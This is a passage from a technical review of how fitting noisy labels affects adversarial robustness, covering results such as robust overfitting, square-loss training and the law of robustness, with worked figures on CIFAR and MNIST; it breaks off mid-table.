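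2. Drop every ball that contains less than 1/(2N) of that class. The dropped balls contain at most half of the class between them, so the remaining balls hold at least μ/4 of all the data.
3. With m examples, every remaining ball very probably contains a training example of that class with a flipped label. The expected number in each ball is at least 2 log(2N/δ), so the chance that any ball has none is small.
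4. The classifier fits the flipped label, so it is wrong at that point. Any two points in a ball of radius ρ/2 are at most ρ apart, so the attacker can move every input of that class in the ball to the point where the classifier is wrong.

The number of balls grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, which makes the theorem hard to apply to images. For MNIST, which has 784 pixels, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would require about 10^784 examples to explain the results seen with 50,000. Real images occupy only a small part of pixel space, but this doesn't seem to reduce the required number enough. On CIFAR-10, attacks of size 0.001 caused 80% error in a network trained with 70% label noise, and attacks of size 0.004 did the same with 10% noise. For the theorem to explain this trade-off, the images would have to vary in fewer than two dimensions.

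No better bound exists without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal construct data on a high-dimensional sphere for which some classifier fits 1.01^d noisy labels in d dimensions and is still robust almost everywhere. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, 1.01^d is about 19 trillion. The training points are so far apart that the classifier can be wrong in a tiny region around each mislabelled point without making many other inputs vulnerable to small changes.

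Real networks must therefore be more vulnerable than fitting alone requires. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that the regions of wrong predictions around mislabelled points spread out. In their illustration, all the data lie on a line in a plane. One classifier is wrong only in tiny intervals on the line, so an attacker can change the prediction for few inputs. In another, the wrong region is narrow on the line but widens just above it, like a T, so a small upward shift changes the prediction for a long stretch of inputs. They conjecture that networks with one hidden layer are vulnerable with far fewer examples than the theorem needs.

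### Noise that is not uniform

An adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt does surprisingly little more damage than uniform noise. Paleka and Sanyal show that uniform noise causes at least half as much adversarial error as the same share of wrong labels placed at the worst possible points, if the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor and test inputs can be moved twice as far.

Label noise that falls mainly on unusual examples can be nearly harmless to robustness. In one example, half of the data comes from a few common groups and half from many rare ones. If annotators mislabel only the rare groups, at twice the rate so that the total number of wrong labels stays the same, a classifier can fit every label and still be robust on nearly all inputs. Most rare groups never appear in the training set, so each wrong label makes the classifier vulnerable on only a tiny share of the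 data.

Human errors seem to be closer to this case. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N until they fitted every label, and compared them with networks that had fitted uniform noise at the same rates, about 9% and 40% respectively. Uniform noise made the networks more vulnerable on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. People also tended to mislabel unusual images, which a network classifies correctly only if it has seen them in training.

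### How closely a model can fit noisy numbers

In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) measure how loose a fit must be to avoid the damage when a model predicts a number instead of a class. They consider models that come within a tolerance of every noisy training value. If the tolerance is at least a certain multiple of √(log n), where n is the number of examples, the best such model is about as robust as the best model with no constraint. The largest of n Gaussian errors also grows in proportion to √(log n), so a safe tolerance is large enough for the model to ignore nearly all the noise.

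If the tolerance stays fixed as n grows, or is zero, the model is less robust. The extra error depends on nr^d, roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach r in d dimensions. While nr^d is small, the extra error is proportional to it. Once nr^d passes 1, the error under attack no longer shrinks towards zero with more data. If nr^d grows faster than log n, the error grows without limit, and a model that predicts zero everywhere does better. More training data makes a closely fitted model less robust to an attack of fixed size, because each new point adds another spike to the fitted function.

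Peng and Yang illustrate this by fitting 80 noisy values of the curve x³ − x. The table gives the median squared error over 100 runs, first without an attack and then with an attacker who can shift each input by 0.05.

| Model | No attack | Shift of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no fitting constraint | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, within about 0.9 of every value | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, within 0.3 of every value | 0.072 | 0.489 |
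| Local polynomial with an exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Two-layer network with an exact fit and the smallest weights | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three models are equally accurate without an attack, so ordinary test error doesn't show the robustness lost through the closer fit. The tolerances come from a result about fitting noisy numbers, and they don't apply directly to classification because a classifier can fit a label without matching a particular output value.

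### Vulnerability without wrong labels

Removing every wrong label would not make ordinary networks robust. Sanyal and colleagues identify a second cause of sensitivity. Standard training tends to produce simple boundaries between classes, and these can pass close to the data. They prove this with small clusters of points on a grid, where the class alternates like the colours of a chessboard. If the data occupy only two neighbouring diagonals, a straight line separates the classes perfectly but passes about 0.35 from the cluster centres, while the chessboard boundary is 0.5 away. Both classifiers fit every label, but the chessboard classifier withstands larger shifts in the input.

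The two causes can also combine. In another of their examples, the class depends on a hidden rule about the binary digits of a number. A learner that considers only such rules cannot fit the flipped labels, so it has a positive training error, but it is perfectly accurate and robust. A learner that can mark off any set of intervals can fit every label and still have no test error, but its adversarial error is then at least 10%.

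An experiment on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups, tested the role of learned features. One ResNet-50 learned the 100 classes, and its scores were then added up within each group. It had a lower adversarial error at every attack strength than a ResNet-50 trained directly on the 20 groups. Both networks learned from the same images with the same noise in the original labels, so the difference must come from the extra detail in the 100-class labels.

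Adversarial training also leaves correct labels unfitted. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary ResNet-50 fitted 99.98% of its training images and reached 95.25% test accuracy. After adversarial training against their strongest attack, it fitted 86.03% and reached 81.62% test accuracy. The unfitted images were often of rare types, such as an unusual kind of cat, and the networks then misclassified similar test images. A rare but correctly labelled image looks much like a mislabelled one during training.

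### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, fitting the training set more closely eventually lowers test accuracy under attack, even on datasets with few wrong labels. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. Its test error under attack fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. The loss on attacked training images kept falling over the same period.

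The table gives the error rate, in percent, on attacked test images at the best point in training and at the end. In the rows marked "total", the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of to each pixel.

| Dataset | Limit on the attack | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 per pixel | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| SVHN | 128/255 total | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 43.2 | 51.4 |
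| CIFAR-10 | 128/255 total | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 128/255 total | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 62.7 | 85.5 |
| ImageNet | 76/255 total | 63.0 | 94.8 |

The best points look slightly better than they should because Rice and colleagues picked them by test error, but most of the gaps are too large for this to explain. Smoother learning-rate schedules produced smoother curves with the same rise. Larger networks did better overall but also overfitted. Weight penalties, mixup and other data augmentation did no better than stopping early. Adding unlabelled data produced some better networks, but their results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

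Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in the field. TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy on altered and unaltered images, had a reported error of 43.4%, which seemed a large improvement. Rice and colleagues matched that error with plain adversarial training by stopping it early. When they trained TRADES to the end, its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%.

Later work confirms the effect but hasn't settled its cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10 the overfitting is mild with shifts of up to 2/255 and worse with larger ones. It explains the effect through the features that classes share, while earlier explanations were based on label noise or differences in loss between training examples. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as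 a central failure of adversarial training. It names sharp loss landscapes and the memorisation of non-robust examples as likely factors, and notes that early stopping and averaging the network's weights over training only partly help.

Some of this could still be label noise. A large enough shift can move an image across the true boundary between two classes, and adversarial training then teaches the network the wrong class for the shifted image. Ruling this out requires data with a known true boundary.

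### Robust overfitting on noiseless data

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) provide such a test in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. They study linear models with more input dimensions d than training examples n, where every training label is correct. The attacker can only make changes that leave the true answer the same. The researchers prove formulas for the error as d and n grow together.

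In their regression model, the true answer depends on one direction in the input space. The fitted model underestimates the effect of that direction and gives some weight to irrelevant directions. These two mistakes count equally in ordinary error, but an attacker can exploit only the weight on irrelevant directions, so that weight counts for more under attack.

A ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, shrinks all the weights and stops the model from fitting the data exactly. This increases the first kind of error and reduces the second. The table applies their formulas to a case with twice as many dimensions as examples and an attack of size 0.4.

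| | Exact fit | Ridge penalty, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Error along the true direction | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Error from irrelevant directions | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary error | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Error under attack | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The penalty makes the model slightly worse on unaltered inputs and slightly better under attack. The gain is small here, but it can't come from fitting fewer wrong labels, because there is no label noise.

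For classification, they adversarially trained a linear classifier on data with eight times as many dimensions as examples. Weakening the penalty after the classifier had fitted every attacked example raised its error under attack, as did running gradient descent for longer. The overfitting persisted when they limited training attacks to those that never crossed the true boundary. They conjecture that to fit the data exactly, the classifier has to keep a safe distance from even the hardest training example, which takes many small weights on irrelevant inputs. An attacker who changes every input slightly can exploit all those weights together.

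When a few training labels were flipped, the classifier could still fit every label, and its training loss went to zero. When more were flipped, an exact fit became impossible, the training loss rose above zero, and the error under attack unexpectedly fell. The wrong labels helped here only because the classifier couldn't fit them. A well-chosen penalty still gave a lower error under attack at every noise rate.

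The proofs cover only linear models. Donhauser and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer to tell the digits 1 and 3 apart, after removing every image that a network had been slow to fit. Stopping early gave clearly higher accuracy under attack than training to the end, so the effect is not limited to linear models, although this is an easy task with only 2,000 training images.

### Squared error and a robust complete fit

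By contrast, *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) finds that networks trained with squared error are more robust than networks trained with cross-entropy, even though both fit the training labels.

Their theorem concerns a very wide network with one hidden layer and two classes with targets of 1 and −1. The classes must be a positive distance apart, and all labels must be correct. With high probability, the trained network then classifies every possible input correctly, and its decision boundary stays at least a fixed distance from all the data, so any smaller change to an input leaves the prediction unchanged. The theorem allows a weight penalty as long as it shrinks with more data. The penalty can also be zero, in which case the network fits the training data completely.

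Squared error pulls the outputs towards 1 and −1, and with enough data the output is at least 1/4 for every input of one class and at most −1/4 for the other. If shifting an input by a length s changes the output by at most K × s^τ, for some constants K and τ, then reaching the boundary, where the output is zero, takes a shift of at least (1/(4K))^(1/τ). With K = 2 and τ = 1, this margin is 0.125.

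Much of the robustness comes from an assumption that training produces a network of limited complexity. This assumption limits how quickly the output can change, much like a bound on the Lipschitz constant. Hu and colleagues know of no similar guarantee for other losses, but cross-entropy may still have the property.

This theorem doesn't conflict with the results of Sanyal and of Paleka, because it assumes correct labels. It is harder to reconcile with the result of Donhauser and colleagues, who also use correct labels. The results probably differ because of how the number of dimensions compares with the number of examples. In the published version, Hu and colleagues specify that the number of dimensions is fixed while the number of examples grows, so the training points eventually fill the space the data occupy. In Donhauser and colleagues' model, the dimensions always outnumber the examples.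 It is unclear which setting better describes CIFAR-10, which has more images than input values per image, but whose images are far from filling pixel space.

Hu and colleagues first tested their predictions on two interlocking spirals with 100 training points each. They trained three networks, one with squared error and two with cross-entropy, and all three reached zero training error. The squared-error network had the lowest test error and the widest margin in almost every run. However, its weight penalty, chosen on validation data, was 0.1, compared with 0.01 and zero for the cross-entropy networks. The stronger penalty probably kept its training loss further from the minimum, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function.

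On CIFAR, they changed only the loss and, in some cases, the learning rate and batch size. The next table gives accuracy on unaltered test images and under two attacks that change each pixel by up to 2/255. AutoAttack, the more demanding of the two, combines four attacks.

| Data and network | Loss | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Cross-entropy | 95.2 | 8.8 | 2.7 |
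| | Squared error | 95.0 | 30.5 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Cross-entropy | 93.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| | Squared error | 95.0 | 37.5 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 79.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| | Squared error | 78.9 | 13.8 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | Cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| | Squared error | 79.7 | 6.5 | 2.7 |

On unaltered images, cross-entropy was slightly more accurate with the ResNets, and squared error was more accurate with the Wide ResNets. Squared error was more accurate with every network under both PGD and AutoAttack, but most of its advantage disappeared under AutoAttack. Much of the gap under PGD therefore exists because PGD works poorly on networks trained with squared error. Raising the squared error of a correct prediction can make the network more confident in the right class, so Hu and colleagues had to try other objectives for the attack. With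 shifts of 8/255, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of every network to zero, so the margins from squared error were still very thin, though wider than those from cross-entropy.

The main CIFAR results don't include training error, but a comparison of label codings in the appendix marks the squared-error runs that failed to fit the training set. None of the squared-error networks in the table above is marked. The marked runs include some that never learned at all and two less accurate Wide ResNets that used a different coding. The robust networks had therefore fitted their training labels, so positive training error can't explain their advantage. The appendix doesn't give their training loss.

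Squared error also helped in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.1% to 40.5% with a three-step training attack and from 41.9% to 44.8% with a seven-step one, while accuracy on unaltered images was about the same or slightly higher. The AutoAttack gains are smaller than the 8.2 points that Rice and colleagues recovered by stopping training early.

### Random noise

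Hu and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the test images. The table gives mean accuracy over five runs, first with cross-entropy and then with squared error, for three noise strengths (standard deviations on a pixel scale from 0 to 1).

| Data and network | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.0 / 90.1 | 69.7 / 70.2 | 41.1 / 42.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 84.8 / 88.5 | 56.6 / 60.9 | 33.7 / 35.8 |
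| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 62.7 / 63.1 | 34.4 / 36.6 | 16.7 / 17.8 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 60.1 / 62.0 | 26.5 / 30.7 | 10.3 / 15.1 |

Squared error did better in every case, in line with Janocha and Czarnecki's result on MNIST digits. The ResNets gained at most about two points from it. The Wide ResNets gained more, though part of their gain was already present on unaltered images.

Random noise is a weak test for the small regions around fitted wrong labels. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, only about 1/55 of the length of a random change lies in any particular direction, so the change very rarely moves an image towards a particular mislabelled example. The CIFAR labels in this test also had no added noise. The small differences in the table therefore do not show how well a network withstands random noise after it has fitted many wrong labels.

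## The smoothness cost of fitting noisy labels exactly

The results in the previous section compare a complete fit with a looser one. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, treat the training loss itself as the variable. They prove that a model whose loss on noisy training data falls below a certain level can't be smooth unless it has a very large number of parameters. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. For a model with P parameters that fits n noisy examples with d input values each, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

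√(nd/P).

Fitting n labels takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant of about 1 takes roughly nd, where d is the input dimension.

### Below the noise level

The theorem applies to squared error with labels between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label given the input, and no model can have a lower expected squared error on new data. If the true labels are 1 and −1 and noise flips a share η of them, σ² is 4η(1 − η), or 0.96 at a noise rate of 40%.

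A model fits below the noise level if its training loss is σ² − ε for some positive ε. The full bound is

(ε/σ) × √(nd/P),

apart from constants and logarithms, so a model only slightly below the noise level can still be quite smooth. For an exact fit, ε equals σ² and the factor in front is σ.

The condition depends on the training loss, not the training error. At 40% noise, a model that outputs 0.01 for every example labelled 1 and −0.01 for every example labelled −1 has zero training error, because every output has the same sign as its label. Its loss is 0.98, which is above the noise level, so the law does not apply.

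Bubeck and Sellke make three main assumptions:

- The noise level is positive. Without noise, the labels could follow a smooth rule that a small, smooth model fits perfectly.
- The parameters have limited size, and a small change in them changes the outputs only a little.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of a random input is very likely to be close to its average.

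Under isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L deviates from its average by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant that depends on the data distribution. Gaussian inputs with typical length 1 satisfy this with c = 1, and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy it with a similar constant. The theorem also covers mixtures, such as one Gaussian cloud per class, if the number of clouds is small compared with n.

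### Why a smooth function can't follow random labels

The proof starts with a single function chosen independently of the data. With d = 3,072, L = 1 and c = 1, the isoperimetry formula implies that the function's output differs from its average by 0.1 or more on fewer than one input in two million. A smooth function of many variables is therefore almost constant on typical data, although it can vary a lot between points that rarely occur.

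To fit random labels of 1 and −1, a function must deviate from its average by at least 1 on about half of the examples, because any average lies at least 1 away from one of the two labels. The chance of such a deviation on one example is at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. The examples are independent, so the chance of fitting all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

A model class offers many functions, and training can pick whichever one happens to fit. With N functions to choose from, the chance that at least one fits is at most

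N × exp(−nd/L²),

which is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². If each of P parameters can take 1,000 values, N is 1,000^P and log N is 6.9P. A fit is then plausible only if L is at least about √(nd/(6.9P)). Real parameters vary continuously, but a fine enough grid of values approximates every function in the class, which is why the theorem limits the size of the parameters and their effect on the outputs.

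For approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke show that a model below the noise level must have outputs that correlate with the noise. Write each label as y = g + z, where g is the average label at that input and z is the noise. The squared error of a model f on one example is then

(g + z − f)² = z² + 2z(g − f) + (g − f)².

Averaged over many examples, z² is close to σ² and zg is close to zero, and the last term is never negative. So the average loss can be as low as σ² − ε only if the average of zf is at least about ε/2. The rest of the proof applies the same counting argument to this correlation.

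The bound holds however the model was found, so compressing a large network doesn't avoid it. If only s of the parameters are nonzero, s replaces P in the bound, up to a logarithmic factor. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, also gains at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network.

### A worked example

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 input values each, so nd is about 154 million. A network with 11 million parameters, roughly the size of a ResNet-18, gives √(154/11), or about 3.7, ignoring constants. This value falls to 1 at about 154 million parameters.

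These figures leave out the factor ε/σ. The next table includes it for an exact fit of two-class labels.

| Share of labels flipped | Noise level σ² | Bound with 11 million parameters | Parameters that bring the bound to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.7 | 6 million |
| 10% | 0.36 | 2.2 | 55 million |
| 40% | 0.96 | 3.7 | 147 million |

With few wrong labels, the bound is weak even for a model that fits all of them.

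Bubeck and Sellke show that the order of the bound is close to the best possible by constructing a smooth function that fits any labels. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are almost always at least 1 apart, so the function can have a smooth bump of the right height around each training point, with no bump reaching another point. Storing each point and its label takes n(d + 1) parameters, or 153.7 million in the example. A function with only 11 million parameters can first project the images onto 220 directions. The projected points lie closer together, so the bumps must be steeper, and the Lipschitz constant rises to the order of √(nd/P).

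The proved constants are far smaller than the example suggests. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) derives a version with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512. For the 11-million-parameter network, its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is below 0.004, too low to rule out any network of practical interest. The law is therefore more useful for showing how smoothness scales with n, d and P than for choosing a network's size.

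Even a function with a Lipschitz constant of 3.7 would be fairly smooth. Changing every pixel by 8/255 shifts a mid-grey CIFAR image by about 6% of its length. On inputs of length 1, a function with this constant can change by at most 0.23 over that distance, far less than the difference of 2 between the labels. The networks that Hu and colleagues tested lost all their accuracy under attacks of this size, so ordinary networks are much rougher than the law requires. Paleka and Sanyal's theorem on fitted label noise leaves a similar gap between theory and observation.

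### Why real images may behave differently

Real images don't fill the space of possible pixel values, so the relevant d may be much smaller than the number of pixels. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of an effective dimension slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10's were also 40, nd would be 2 million, and the bound for the 11-million-parameter network would fall from 3.7 to 0.43. These estimates may be too low for this purpose, because data concentrated in a small region behave as though they had a higher dimension.

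Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, nd, the number of examples times the effective dimension, is about 1 to 10 million. This is closer to the experimental results than the rule of one parameter per example, but they call the comparison "highly speculative". The range for the effective dimension spans a factor of ten, and the experiments measured accuracy under attack on new images, whereas the law is about training loss and the Lipschitz constant. The attacks also limited the change to each pixel rather than the total length of the change. For ImageNet, the same reasoning predicts that a good robust model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers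 were training robustly in 2021 had at most about a billion.

The law is much weaker without isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), Wu, Huang and Zhang prove a bound of order √(n/P) for any inputs in a bounded region, which is 0.07 in the CIFAR example. They also prove a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters. This second bound arises because many points in a bounded space must lie close together, and fitting different labels at neighbouring points requires a steep slope. With 50,000 points, n^(1/d) is 2.9 in 10 dimensions, 1.3 in 40, and barely above 1 in 3,072.

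Peter's 2026 result lies between these cases. It covers log-concave data, which can have heavier tails than a Gaussian, as when each input value follows a Laplace distribution. The original bound holds with the same constant if P times a logarithmic factor is at most about 61n. The CIFAR network has 220 parameters per training image, so it does not meet this condition. The bound is then multiplied by a factor of order √(n/P), again leaving out logarithms, which reduces it from 3.7 to about 0.25. Peter also constructs log-concave data for which this reduction actually occurs, though only for models with an enormous number of parameters per example.

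### Cross-entropy

*A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the law to cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers. Bregman divergences are a family of losses, including squared error and cross-entropy, for which the best prediction is the average label given the input. For each of these losses, the training loss splits into the noise level, a nonnegative term and several terms that average to zero. Only one of these terms depends on how the model's outputs vary with the noise, so the original proof carries over.

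For cross-entropy, the noise level is the conditional entropy of the label given the input. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise it is 1.55, which is also Toner and Storkey's entropy floor. The law puts no limit on the smoothness of a network whose training cross-entropy stays at that floor. Training with label smoothing usually takes a network below the noise level, because with a smoothing of 0.1 its cross-entropy on the given labels can fall to 0.09.

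The bound applies to the scores before softmax. It is of order (ε/K) × √(nd/P) for K classes, so it is ten times weaker with ten classes. It also weakens as the maximum allowed size of the scores grows, because that maximum appears in the logarithm that multiplies P.

Two conditions limit its use on noisy datasets. First, every label must have at least some minimum probability at every input. Symmetric noise satisfies this, but clean labels and noise that only turns trucks into automobiles do not. Second, the number of examples must be at least a constant times K³/ε². For 100 classes, K³ is a million, while CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images.

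### Two-layer networks with arbitrary weights

The law does not hold in general without a limit on the size of the parameters, since Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate it. The two-layer case remained open, though Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that a two-layer network with m hidden units that fits n random labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m), however large its weights are. This bound matches the general law, since such a network has about md parameters.

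Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proves the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for activations made of straight pieces, including ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Because the weights can be arbitrarily large, a grid over them would need infinitely many points, so Shmalo instead counts the functions that the networks can compute.

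Each ReLU unit bends the function along a flat surface in input space. At a typical point on that surface no other unit bends, so the change in slope there equals that unit's contribution. A function with Lipschitz constant L can't change slope by more than 2L, so each unit contributes at most 2L, and huge weights that cancel each other out don't enlarge the set of smooth functions the network can represent. With 50,000 examples and 5,000 hidden units, the lower bound on L is about 3.2 before constants and the logarithm. Shmalo constructs a network with 2n hidden units that fits the labels with a bounded Lipschitz constant when the points are well separated. The argument about bends does not cover smooth activations, because they have no sharp bends.

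### Measuring the distance to the decision boundary

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of robustness for classifiers, because multiplying all the scores by ten makes it ten times larger without changing any prediction. In *The Price of Robustness* (2026), von Berg, Fono and colleagues instead use class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier assigns to a different class. Class stability also works for classifiers whose scores are discontinuous.

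Their law also uses training error in place of training loss. For two classes and a finite set of classifiers, it sets an upper limit on the class stability of any classifier whose training error is at least ε below the lowest error any classifier in the set can achieve on new data. Let P be the logarithm of the number of classifiers. When P is well above n, the limit is of order (1/ε) × √(P/(nd)). In the CIFAR example, √(P/(nd)) is 0.27, the inverse of 3.7. With only one parameter per training image, it is 0.018. These values are for inputs of length about 1.

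The law based on training error covers a case that the cross-entropy law misses. At 40% noise, a network that has memorised every wrong label with low confidence can have a cross-entropy loss equal to the entropy of the noise, and the cross-entropy law applies only when the loss is below that level. The law based on training error still applies, because the network's training error is zero, which is below 40%. Extending the result to networks with continuous parameters requires a stricter measure, the average gap between the scores divided by their Lipschitz constant, and the classifiers must again have smooth scores.

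Von Berg and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048, until the networks fitted at least 99% of the training labels. They estimated class stability by attacking each image with increasing strength until the prediction changed. Stability rose with width and followed the same trend as accuracy on unaltered test images, but the size of the weights did not follow that trend. Stability also rose with width in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and in networks with step-shaped activations on MNIST.

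The direction agrees with the law, but the experiments don't test its formula because they varied the network's size but not n, d or the noise rate. An attack can also miss the nearest boundary, which makes the estimated distances too large. The fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, so much of what they fitted may have been patterns that this kind of network can't learn properly rather than wrong labels, and the theorem treats both as noise.

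### From smoothness to accuracy under attack

Bubeck and Sellke describe the link between their law and error under attack on new data as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove part of it for squared error. If a model has Lipschitz constant L and training loss J, an attacker who can move inputs by ρ can raise its training loss to at most (√J + Lρ)². The expected loss on new data can't be below σ², with or without an attack. The gap between loss under attack on new data and on training data is therefore at least

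σ² − (√J + Lρ)².

If a model with L = 1 fits all the labels exactly at 40% noise and an attacker can move inputs by 0.3, the loss under attack is at most 0.09 on the training data and at least 0.96 on new data. A smooth model that fits the noise therefore looks much more robust on its training set than it is elsewhere. The new data also have noisy labels, so most of the gap comes from errors no model could avoid, and the result doesn't determine accuracy against the true labels. More and colleagues report no experiments.

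A large network isn't necessarily smooth, either. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) showing that random-feature models, in which only the last layer learns, stay sensitive to input changes however many parameters they have. With a suitable activation, a different simplified model of network training becomes robust once P reaches about nd. A smooth fit therefore requires both enough parameters and a suitable kind of model.

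### Models that stay above the noise level

The law gives a lower bound on the roughness of models that fit noise, but it does not imply that a model whose training loss is above the noise level is smooth. For example, a model could output zero everywhere except for one spike of height 1, which rises over a distance of 0.001 and contains no training point. With labels of 1 and −1, its training loss is 1, above any noise level, and its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. Training may rarely produce such a function, but the theorem does not exclude it.

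The Lipschitz constant is a function's steepest slope anywhere, even where inputs almost never fall. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit noisy labels exactly while its average squared slope is exponentially small. A high Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't show that an attacker can change the prediction for many typical inputs, which is what adversarial accuracy measures.

They suggest that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the need for a huge model, and they cite Rice and colleagues' experiments on early stopping as confirmation. Those experiments support the suggestion only loosely. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point by test error under attack, not by a measured noise level, and their smaller gap between the best and final epochs doesn't show that the stopped networks had low Lipschitz constants. Das and colleagues list early stopping and other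 forms of underfitting as an open problem for the theory.

### How loose a fit has to be in regression

The previous section's results on how closely a model can safely fit noisy numbers come from a minimax analysis by Peng and Yang. The analysis finds the lowest worst-case error, over all smooth true functions, that any method can achieve while fitting every training value within the tolerance, so a better architecture can't reduce that error.

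For a true function with a bounded slope, the squared error under an attack of size r has three parts. One is of order r², because the true value itself changes when the input moves. Another is the usual statistical error, which shrinks as n grows. The constraint adds the third part, which is the average, over inputs, of the largest value of

(size of the noise − tolerance)²

among the training points within the attacker's reach, counting only points where the noise exceeds the tolerance. If a training value is off by 1.2 and the tolerance is 0.3, the model must be wrong by at least 0.9 at that point, and an attacker can move nearby inputs there.

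Without an attack, fitting noisy labels exactly doesn't worsen the order of the error, because the model can confine its errors to tiny regions around the training points. With an attack, the √(log n) threshold from the previous section applies, and Peng and Yang prove that it is nearly sharp. If the tolerance grows only as a smaller power of log n, and the attacker can typically reach at least one training point, the error can't shrink as fast as n^(-c) for any fixed c > 0.

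A simulation illustrates how more data harms close fits, as the previous section explained. The true function was x + cos(3x), with shifts of up to 0.1. Raising the number of examples from 80 to 300 increased the median error under attack from 1.233 to 2.246 for a local polynomial that fitted every value exactly, but lowered it from 0.191 to 0.121 for an unconstrained local polynomial.

This is compatible with the law of robustness, which allows an exact fit to be smooth if the model is large enough. Peng and Yang keep the dimension d fixed while n grows, so training points eventually crowd together and no number of parameters can fit their different noise values smoothly. With 50,000 points and r = 0.5, nr^d, the rough number of training points within reach, is about 49 in 10 dimensions and less than one ten-millionth in 40. For images, the loss of smoothness from exact fitting again depends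 on their effective dimension, which nobody knows precisely.

Peng and Yang also trained a neural network with three hidden layers to predict cars' fuel economy from weight and horsepower, with the inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They trained it on 300 of 392 cars and repeated this for 100 random splits. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the median squared error on the remaining cars rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. When an attack shifted each input by up to 0.1, the median error rose from 1.313 to 3.042 over the same epochs. The best epoch to stop training was 20 for the error under attack and 30 for the ordinary error.

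When they used all the available features, the error under attack grew less relative to the ordinary error. They attribute this to the higher dimension, in line with the theory. But the added features also explain more of the differences in fuel economy, so the network had less noise to fit.

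## Does incomplete fitting cause the robustness?

Robust losses and loss floors often leave wrong labels unfitted, and the resulting classifiers are often more accurate on clean data. The incomplete fit may be the reason, or it may be a side effect of something else that improves accuracy, such as a different learning rate or better features. Telling these apart requires experiments that change how much a network fits and keep everything else the same.

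### Why training error can't settle the question

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, 400 of them mislabelled, and two classifiers each match 600 of the given labels.

| | Correct labels fitted | Wrong labels fitted | Training error | Inputs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 600 of 600 | 0 of 400 | 40% | 1,000 |
| Classifier B | 360 of 600 | 240 of 400 | 40% | at most 520 |

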